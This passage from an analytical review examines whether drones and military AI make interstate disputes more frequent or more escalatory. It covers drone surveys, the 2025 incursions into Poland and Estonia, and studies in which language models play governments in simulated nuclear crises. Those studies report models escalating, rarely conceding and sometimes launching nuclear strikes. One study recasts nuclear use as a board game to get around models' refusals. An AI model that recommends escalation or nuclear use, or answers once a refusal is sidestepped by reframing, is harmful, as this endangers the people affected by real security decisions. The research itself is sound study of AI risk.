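Woodhams and Borrie, in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, cite the same episode as an example of drones raising tensions, because a drone incursion prompted the first Israeli strikes. Israel also struck Syrian forces that July after a Syrian drone crossed into its airspace. In both cases, the state that escalated was the one whose airspace the drone had entered, whereas the theory's best-tested claim is that a state shows restraint after losing its own drone.

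Woodhams and Borrie also warn that drones can send unintended signals. In December 2017, India lost control of an unarmed drone, which crossed the disputed border with China. China accused India of invading its airspace, but the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. An armed drone might have caused more alarm, and it can be hard to tell from the ground whether a drone is armed.

### Drones that change who would win

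Lin-Greenberg's experiments mostly treat a drone as a replacement for a crewed aircraft. The political scientist Jason Lyall worries more that drones will change who would win a war. In a 2020 essay carried by Al Majalla as *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, he argues that cheap armed drones tempt states to seize territory or restart frozen conflicts.

His best example is the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan converted old biplanes to fly without crews and used them as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed them with attack drones. Other drones found targets for its artillery. The attacker's weapons were also cheaper, as a Turkish TB2 drone cost about $5 million and the Russian-made Pantsir air-defence system about $14 million.

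Fighting was already under way in Lyall's other main cases, in Libya, Syria and Ukraine, so they are better evidence that drones help win wars than that drones start them. He also notes that nine of the ten countries expected to acquire armed drones next had long-running territorial disputes or internal wars. This is a reason to worry about how they will use the drones, but such countries are more likely than most to fight even without drones.

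One of Lyall's examples illustrates both his argument and Lin-Greenberg's. In February 2020, a Syrian airstrike killed 36 Turkish soldiers, and Turkey retaliated with drones that destroyed dozens of tanks and other vehicles. The deaths of soldiers provoked the retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg would expect, but drones made it easier to carry out. So even if states respond with more restraint when they lose drones than when they lose people, drones may still help a state that has decided to escalate for another reason.

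In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) expected drones to have little effect on relations between states, because the drones of that time were vulnerable to air defences and could not hold territory. They thought surveillance drones might even calm some border disputes by making surprise attacks harder, as reconnaissance satellites might.

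In the wars Lyall describes, drones repeatedly got past Russian-made air defences, which weakens the first part of this assessment. Horowitz and his co-authors had limited their claim to the drones then in use and warned that swarms and stealth could change it. Their argument about surveillance applies mainly to borders in peacetime, so it does not depend on whether drones can survive a war.

### Adding up frequency and escalation

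Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never says whether "more frequent" but "less escalatory" disputes would mean more or less violence overall. Suppose there are 100 disputes, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming a war, so 5 wars are expected. If drones raise the number of disputes to 150 and lower the risk to 3 percent, the expected number of wars falls to 4.5. If the risk falls only to 4 percent, the expected number rises to 6.

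More generally, if drones multiply the number of disputes by k, the risk of escalation must fall below 1/k of its old value for wars to become rarer. If that risk starts at 5 percent, it must fall below 3.3 percent when disputes increase by half and below 1.7 percent when they triple.

The severity of the wars matters too. Suppose a war kills 10,000 people on average and any other dispute kills 5. If the number of disputes rose from 100 to 150 but the share that became wars fell from 5 to 3 percent, expected deaths would fall from about 50,500 to about 45,700. The additional minor disputes would add about 250 deaths. If drones also made each war 11 percent deadlier, the reduction in deaths would disappear.

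We can make a rough version of this calculation for retaliatory strikes using Lin-Greenberg's surveys of officers. Suppose a government considers 100 missions, its officers decide which to launch, the opponent shoots down aircraft at the rates in the intruder survey, and the government responds at the rates in the shootdown survey.

| Out of 100 proposed missions | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
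| Missions launched | 31 | 63 |
| Aircraft shot down | 3.2 | 32 |
| Retaliatory airstrikes | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Each drone loss is less likely to lead to an airstrike, but drones produce nearly four times as many airstrikes because many more of them are lost. Drones would reduce the total only if fewer than about 6 percent of drone losses led to an airstrike. The survey figure is 21 percent, though none of the four drone teams in the wargame proposed an airstrike.

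The table is only an illustration, because it multiplies answers about three different hypothetical situations, each from a small sample. A retaliatory airstrike is also far from a war. But the table shows that drones could increase the number of serious clashes even if all three of Lin-Greenberg's survey findings are correct.

Drones are most likely to reduce escalation where they replace crewed aircraft that would have flown anyway. A drone flight that a government would not have risked with a crewed aircraft adds a chance of a clash, though the intelligence it collects may help prevent a worse one. Alnajar points out that although Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones narrow the bargaining range, he omits this from his caveats when he suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports.

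### Drone incidents since 2024

The systematic case studies in *The Remote Revolution* end in May 2022, so later incidents can partly test the book's theory. Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 is a poor test because Iran fired drones and missiles together, so Israel's response does not show how it would have reacted to drones alone.

Two Russian incursions in September 2025 allow a closer comparison. On the night of 9–10 September, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. According to Sydorenko (2025), NATO forces fired on Russian aircraft or weapons inside alliance territory for the first time. Later that month, three crewed Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

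NATO's choices match those of the officers in Lin-Greenberg's intruder survey, and the shootdowns in Poland did not lead to a wider conflict. Polish officials condemned the incursion but did not call it an attack or invoke Article 5, NATO's collective-defence clause (Kavanagh, 2025, *Poland's drone scare is not grounds for Nato escalation*).

The comparison is less informative about escalation, because the crewed incursion did not escalate either. Nobody shot down a Russian jet, so we cannot compare Russia's response to losing drones with its response to losing a pilot. The drones were also cheap decoys, and Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) reports that 15 to 17 of them fell when they ran out of fuel. Russia had little reason to retaliate for the few that NATO destroyed.

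Whether the incident supports the claim about frequency depends on why it happened. The Strategist's *With drone incursion, Russia pushes against the thickest part of NATO’s shield* (2025) interprets it as a deliberate probe. If so, drones probably made it possible, since sending 20 crewed aircraft into Poland would have been far more dangerous. Russia's defence ministry said the drones had strayed during strikes on Ukraine, an explanation Poland rejected. If they did stray, drones still caused more border incidents, but through error in an existing war and not because leaders had become more willing to confront NATO.

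Fear of a wider war may also explain the restraint. An article in War on the Rocks notes that drones, missiles and debris had landed in Poland and Romania several dozen times since 2022, and argues that Putin has been careful to avoid a direct clash with NATO. Rivals with less to fear from each other might respond differently to the same incursion.

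## Experiments with AI in simulated crises

Lin-Greenberg studied the effect of drones by telling some officers that an aircraft had a crew and others that it did not. Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI. Because the dispute data end in 2014, these experiments are the only direct evidence on AI and decisions to use force. They examine what people choose when AI advises them or backs an opponent's threat, what an AI model chooses when it plays a government, and how much governments would let AI decide. A model that escalates in a simulation could affect real disputes only if a government acted on its advice.

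### People who use or face AI

The RAND Corporation's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame in which players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Because RAND ran only one game and had no comparison group, it could show how AI might cause escalation but not how often it would.

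Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments on British members of parliament and members of the public to test whether a nuclear threat is more credible when an automated system would carry it out. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia. Automation could make threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, sees troubling implications for crisis stability. A successful threat may end a crisis early, but a system that leaders cannot call off makes any accident more dangerous. Both effects concern escalation, since the scenario starts with an invasion.

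Other researchers study automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who took part in an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn. Respondents had to identify a military target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use AI appropriately, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause. Horowitz and Kahn had found automation bias mainly among people who knew a little about AI, while those who knew least tended to distrust it.

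This research is somewhat relevant to the onset of disputes, because misidentifying an aircraft could start one. But the task ends with the identification, before anyone decides whether to shoot.

In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against a Russia run by ChatGPT. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT was instructed to weigh Russia's priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation on every turn. Because the AI stood in for human leaders in Moscow, the game tested AI as a wargaming tool and does not show what would happen if Russia's leaders relied on AI themselves.

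### The first language-model wargames

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play every side of a wargame. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models were Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base), all now long out of date. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all the models escalated early and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model whose developer had not trained it further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

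Some of these games began from a neutral situation, with no invasion or cyber attack, so they could in principle measure onset. But Rivera and colleagues calculated an escalation score instead of counting new disputes. A de-escalatory action scored −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so a country that launched one nuclear attack and made thirty peace offers would score zero, the same as a country that did nothing.

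Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and details of the scenario strongly affected the models' answers. The comparison with experts makes this study unusually useful, but it too measures behaviour once a crisis has begun.

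Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral version of the Rivera game to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. With the default prompt and a high randomness setting, the average score was 6.37.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
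| Reduce randomness almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The two most effective changes cut military posturing by more than 40 percent and violent escalation by more than 80 percent. Some of these actions would count as displays or uses of force, so these results are about the closest the language-model wargames come to measuring how often disputes start.

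Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results suggest that much of the escalation in such games depends on settings a user can change. But some escalation occurred under every setting, and they tested only one model. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A prompt that discourages force might also discourage the threats that deter an attack.

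### What makes a model favour an invasion

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave models 640 prompts. Each prompt made the model the leader of a nuclear-armed major power, described a plan for military intervention, and asked whether to order an invasion within a month. The model answered with a score from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The prompts covered five situations, including a preemptive war and an attack on a self-governing island, and varied seven facts. GPT-4o-mini answered each prompt 100 times, and its 64,000 answers averaged 35.

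| Fact in the prompt | Low version | High version | Effect of the high version on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Economic damage | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
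| The invader's military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |

High public support and a high chance of victory together add about 48 points, while all four costs together subtract about 29. Chupilkin concludes that costs influence the model less. But this ranking depends on how far apart the low and high versions of each factor are. Public support rises from a quarter to almost two-thirds, while civilian deaths may only double. Comparing no civilian deaths with 100,000 might produce a much larger effect.

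Chupilkin also gave one of the five situations to four other models. The results differed in their details, although Chupilkin describes them as remarkably consistent. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, a high chance of victory lowered the score by 8 points and a closing window raised it by 19. For GPT-4o, no fact changed the score by more than 2.3 points.

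In several of the situations, the model's country has already massed troops near its target, which could count as a display of force. If it does, invading would escalate an existing dispute to war rather than start a new one.

The model also cannot offer the other side a settlement. It can only invade or hold back, so it cannot use a better chance of victory to get better terms, as states can in Fearon's theory.

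### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale but showed the models only the verbal descriptions.

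In 95 percent of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76 percent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The menu included eight kinds of concession, but no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time.

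The 95 percent figure may slightly overstate how often the models launched nuclear weapons. Payne's threshold covers every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats. The program also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming an action one to three steps higher, so a threat could accidentally become a strike.

Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* turned this result into a mock headline to show how easily the study could lead to misleading news.

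GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 percent of its games when there was one. Its most escalatory action was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and making strategic nuclear threats in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account for some of the change.

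Several features of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. One scenario included a warning that only decisive nuclear action could prevent destruction. In another, whichever side held more territory at the deadline got all the disputed minerals. The two sides could make concessions but could not sign an agreement to divide what they were fighting over.

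Payne replies that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Each model played both sides, and behaviour varied widely under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in forty turns. This variation is good evidence that the rules did not determine the outcome, but they may still have made escalation more common overall. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

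The study provides no evidence about onset. Every game starts in a crisis, with one side assigned the role of aggressor.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used many short questions instead of long games. In its 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis or conflict. The five options are based on the MID hostility levels: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Eight models each answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order.

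Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot tell whether officials would make fewer threats.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42 percent. Two officials who asked DeepSeek the same question could easily get very different advice.

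The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points for any model. An earlier benchmark led by Jensen found models most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, so the pattern seems to depend on the questions or the models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because real states also have different nuclear policies.

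To check whether their menu had forced the models' answers, they repeated some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. In most of these cases, at least one reviewer judged the model's proposed alternative to be closest to the answer it had usually given before. The menu mattered more for arms control, where models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and always proposed conditional cooperation instead. The escalation menu also lacks conditional deals.

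These scenarios also concern what happens inside a crisis. In a separate set, the models chose how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme, a decision that could start a new dispute. No model picked the strongest intervention in more than 9 percent of its answers, but the intervention options do not correspond to hostility levels.

### Training or the rules of the game?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' behaviour to their training data. Classic writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that wargames are a method for studying human judgement,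 so games between models show how the models behave but not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, letting the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear attacks occurred only in a third version, in which League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

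This experiment is unusual in adding a new weapon to an otherwise similar crisis, and the weapon did not lead to war. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also removed both the assigned goals and the menu from Payne's design, and they say they cannot tell which change mattered.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested a more extreme case, in which nine models advised a country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

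Some models launched almost every time, even when their side was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when prompted in English but in none when prompted in Japanese. When Touchent kept the English prompt and told the model to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When told to reason in Japanese instead, the model launched in 37 percent of runs. The game's rules were the same in both languages, so training matters too.

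GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which allows a rough comparison of their designs.

| Study | The model's task | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent, in English | Win a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | A nuclear launch in every run |
| Payne, with a deadline | Gain territory from a nuclear rival before time runs out | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game |
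| Payne, without a deadline | Gain territory over as many as 40 turns | Crossed the threshold in 17 percent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, with no game to win | Nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, since a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question offers only one. Still, the results vary too widely for any one study to establish how willing GPT-5.2 is to use them. This variation supports League and Dawson's view that the design of the game has a large effect. Models also behave differently under the same rules, so the results depend on the model too.

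### What governments would delegate

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has committed to leaving decisions on nuclear use to humans. These commitments do not cover the alerts, patrols and interceptions that can start an ordinary dispute. AI could also influence a nuclear decision without making it, by shaping the assessments and options that leaders see. Payne expects AI to become more involved in choosing targets, judging the risk of escalation and communicating in a crisis, even if it never gets authority to launch nuclear weapons.

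*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveys public support for military AI in nine countries. For both lethal and non-lethal uses, it covers AI that advises people, AI that acts with a human involved, and AI that acts alone. Public opinion may limit what governments do, but the survey does not measure what they would delegate to AI in a crisis.

A model's effect on disputes depends on what it recommends, how people respond to its advice and how governments use it. Suppose officials acting alone would threaten force in 10 of 100 tense situations, while a model would recommend doing so in 20. If officials always consulted the model but followed it only a quarter of the time, there would be 12.5 threats. If they consulted it in only a fifth of situations, and still followed it a quarter of the time, there would be 10.5. That is 5 percent more threats than officials would make alone, although the model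 recommends them twice as often.

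## Which findings carry over to AI, and what a direct test would need

Armed forces use AI for many different jobs, so no single earlier weapon is a good guide to all of them. Software that searches satellite images has little in common with software that steers a drone, and each resembles a different one of the technologies covered in the earlier studies.

### What armed forces use AI for

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, argues that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military operation is a more urgent problem than fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons are not new. The US Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

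American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in their war with Iran. According to an article carried by Ubirata Online, they used AI to combine intelligence and to help prioritize targets and plan operations. The 2026 feature *How AI could make wars go nuclear* notes that the main users so far have been forces that already had overwhelming advantages over their opponents, such as America's and Israel's, and countries fighting a much larger enemy, such as Ukraine.

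These cases show how AI changes the conduct of a war between unequal sides. They provide little evidence on whether AI causes new disputes or how two equally matched states would behave if both had it.

### Surveillance without visible satellites

Early and Gartzke found fewer deadly disputes when either state in a pair had reconnaissance satellites. Their explanation requires that the defender can see an attack coming and that the attacker knows this in advance. AI can help defenders see attacks coming by searching far more images than human analysts could. The finding should therefore carry over to AI that detects large military build-ups, provided that potential attackers expect it to detect them.

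Attackers may not expect this, because they can track a satellite but cannot see an upgrade to the software that reads its images. They might launch an attack that the defender has already detected, in which case AI would make the attack less successful without preventing it. The defender could announce what its software can do, but that would help attackers work out what to conceal.

AI may also make forces harder to find. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues argue that AI could change the competition between hiding and finding, and recommend that the US military use AI for deception. If hiding improves faster than finding, surprise attacks could become easier.

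Better surveillance can also encourage a first strike. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones and AI might track mobile missile launchers or nuclear-armed submarines closely enough to threaten a country's ability to retaliate. In the earlier first-strike example, each side's cost of war was 0.15, and satellites cut the advantage of striking first from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose the same surveillance also let the first attacker destroy its opponent's missiles, adding 0.25 to that advantage. The advantage would then be 0.35, more than the combined cost of war of 0.30, and no stable settlement would remain.

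Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be reliable soon. An attacker would have to locate launchers across a large country at the same moment and pass their positions to its weapons before the launchers moved. Underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating. But a government that fears losing its missiles may put them on higher alert even if the tracking is unreliable, and an alert can count as a display of force.

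### Drones without an operator

Lin-Greenberg found that officers were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, more willing to shoot drones down, and less inclined to retaliate after losing one. The last finding is the most likely to carry over to autonomous aircraft, because no crew dies in the crash whether a person or a computer was steering.

His findings about attacks are less certain to apply to AI, because a remote operator still controlled the drones he studied and could hold fire if a target looked wrong. The 2018 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* explains why armed forces may give up this human control. As combat becomes faster, humans can't react quickly enough, so requiring a supervisor to approve each shot becomes a liability.

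Suppose software mistakes a harmless aircraft for a threat once in every 1,000 patrols, and a human operator catches nine of every ten mistakes. With 1,000 patrols a year, one wrongful attack would occur every ten years on average. If the government removes the operators and flies 10,000 patrols a year, it should expect ten wrongful attacks a year. The software would have to make mistakes 100 times less often to bring the rate back to one attack every ten years.

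A wrongful attack by an autonomous drone could also kill a pilot on the other side, and respondents in Lin-Greenberg's surveys were much more supportive of retaliation after a death. The state that sent the drone could call the attack a malfunction. That might let both governments avoid escalation, but only if the attacked state believed the explanation or preferred to accept it.

Lin-Greenberg's respondents considered the loss of a single aircraft, and a government might react quite differently to losing 500. This difference may matter for AI because the military analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, said he expects a shift over several decades towards large swarms of autonomous drones.

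### An expected lead in AI

A state that expects a rival to gain a large AI advantage faces the commitment problem described earlier, so it may attack before the rival grows stronger.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

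The two-period model in the theory section gives one possible reason. Suppose each side loses 0.1 by going to war and the AI advantage is worth 40 percentage points in either case.

| | Chance of winning now | Chance if it waits | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State trying to keep a monopoly | 90% | 50% | 1.7 | 1.6 | Attack |
| State trying to prevent a monopoly | 50% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 | Wait |

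The state with the monopoly attacks because it is very likely to win today. Its rival faces an equally large loss of power but would have an even chance of winning a war now. A longer future would make waiting less attractive to both.

According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter that quotes RAND's research on the subject, four things determine the risk:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
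- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the expected shift in power is smaller and a rival has time to catch up. Governments can also make an attack less useful by dispersing and protecting data centres.

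Fearon doubts that the shift could be large enough between nuclear-armed states. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even a state with AGI could not safely take large amounts of territory from an opponent able to destroy some of its cities. The weaker side could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its plans at random, or smuggle warheads into the other country if missile defences improved. An attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike at full scale. Fearon considers terrorism and political subversion more serious risks.

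His argument is about what AGI could actually do, but governments act on what they believe. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. Exercises described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential* provide a little evidence that beliefs matter in this way. Participants advised the US government on a rival's apparent AGI breakthrough, and those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response. However, an aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences.

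Dispute counts might entirely miss preventive sabotage or cyber attacks on a data centre, because these could remain secret and COW counts only explicit acts. But if one government explicitly threatened to bomb another's data centre, the threat would count as a dispute even if it worked and no attack followed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes a proposed strategy under which great powers would threaten to attack one another's AI projects to enforce limits.

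### Decisions at machine speed

None of the earlier data sets covers a technology that could make a series of military decisions faster than officials can follow. Ballistic missiles leave less time to respond, but people still decide whether to launch them. Mettler and Reiter's finding that crises escalated less when the target had missiles is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if software chose the response.

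Horowitz sets out arguments in both directions. AI may speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then give commanders advance permission to launch, or plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning. Hurried people also rely more on quick judgements. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned in an earlier talk that fear of a rapid defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to automate first strikes.

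On the other hand, software that recognizes a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons and to reject systems that don't work. Horowitz concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

He predicts that users will tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, before their trust comes to match its performance. Overconfidence would be especially dangerous in an early-warning system, because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but an officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

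The size of the danger also depends on how secure a state's nuclear forces are. Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI, while states that fear losing their weapons may accept more automation. If he is right, the same software could be more dangerous in one country than in another.

### Major wars and smaller conflicts

According to RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, Burdette, Mueller and colleagues (2025) consider shifts in power, preventive war, lower barriers to aggression, conflicts that leaders start abroad to distract from social upheaval at home, accidents, and bad advice from AI. They think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and diplomatic institutions provide further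 protection.

Most of these restraints operate after a confrontation has begun, so minor disputes could become more common even if the assessment is right. The assessment is also based on theory and history, since there has been no AI-driven crisis between great powers to study.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether smaller conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states, could grow into great-power wars. In their main model, the risk is the product of four factors: the rate of smaller conflicts, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of those in which attempts to calm the situation fail.

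They do not put numbers on these quantities, but an invented example shows how the model works. Suppose there are 50 smaller conflicts in a decade. Great powers take opposite sides in 20 percent of them, 10 percent of those produce serious pressure to escalate, and diplomacy then succeeds 90 percent of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If AI raises the involvement rate to 25 percent and the escalation rate to 12 percent, and lowers diplomacy's success rate to 85 percent, the expected number rises to 0.225. The drop of only five percentage points in diplomacy's success rate raises its failure rate by half, from 10 to 15 percent.

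Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make it cheaper for great powers to support one side and easier to deny doing so. Autonomous weapons could hit a great power's forces by mistake, and false information could disrupt talks. They also think AI might improve early warning, and that deniable support can let a great power pursue limited aims without a direct clash. On balance, they think the risk is somewhat likely to rise, but they are more confident about the direction than the size, which may be small.

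The obvious objection is that dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts produced no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high and good management contained it. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. But the alarms could equally be evidence that the system was robust, since officials resolved every one without a nuclear launch.

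A record of zero also doesn't show that the risk of escalation was negligible. If 40 independent proxy conflicts each had a 7 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The count is also zero only if it is limited to wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, and COW classes China as a major power from 1950.

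None of this evidence shows whether AI will increase the number of disputes. Kempkey and colleagues mostly take the rate of smaller conflicts as given and ask what follows from it.

### Measuring who has military AI

A direct test would first need a yearly record of each country's military AI. For civilian use, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) uses data from Microsoft products to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI. The global average was 15 percent, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with 59 percent each. This would be a poor substitute for a military measure, because office workers' use of AI is weak evidence of what an army has put into service. No comparable public measure appears to exist for armed forces.

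Research spending would also be a misleading measure of military AI capability. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) warns that academic projects with military funding may never become usable military systems, and that leading German institutes rarely pass their research directly to the armed forces. Governments may not provide better data themselves. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit on responsible military AI, so they seem unlikely to publish yearly inventories of their military AI systems.

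Researchers would probably have to code adoption from procurement records, military exercises, recovered equipment and news reports. They could score each country 0 for no evidence of adoption, 1 for trials, 2 for systems in service and 3 for use in operations. Surveillance, decision support, autonomous weapons and cyber operations would need separate scores, since the analogies above predict different effects. The data should also record when other governments learned of a system, because a rival may react before the system enters service.

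Secrecy would still lead researchers to misclassify some pairs of states, making any effect of AI harder to detect. Suppose AI doubles a pair's yearly risk of a dispute from 1 to 2 percent, but researchers put a fifth of the pairs in each group into the wrong one. The apparent risks become 1.2 and 1.8 percent, and a study would need nearly three times as much data to detect the difference.

### Onset, escalation and comparison pairs

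COW's planned extension to 2024 would help only a little. If armed forces began using modern AI widely in 2022, the extension would add three years of relevant data, or 900 dyad-years for 300 pairs of states. Researchers would have to keep extending the list by the same rules.

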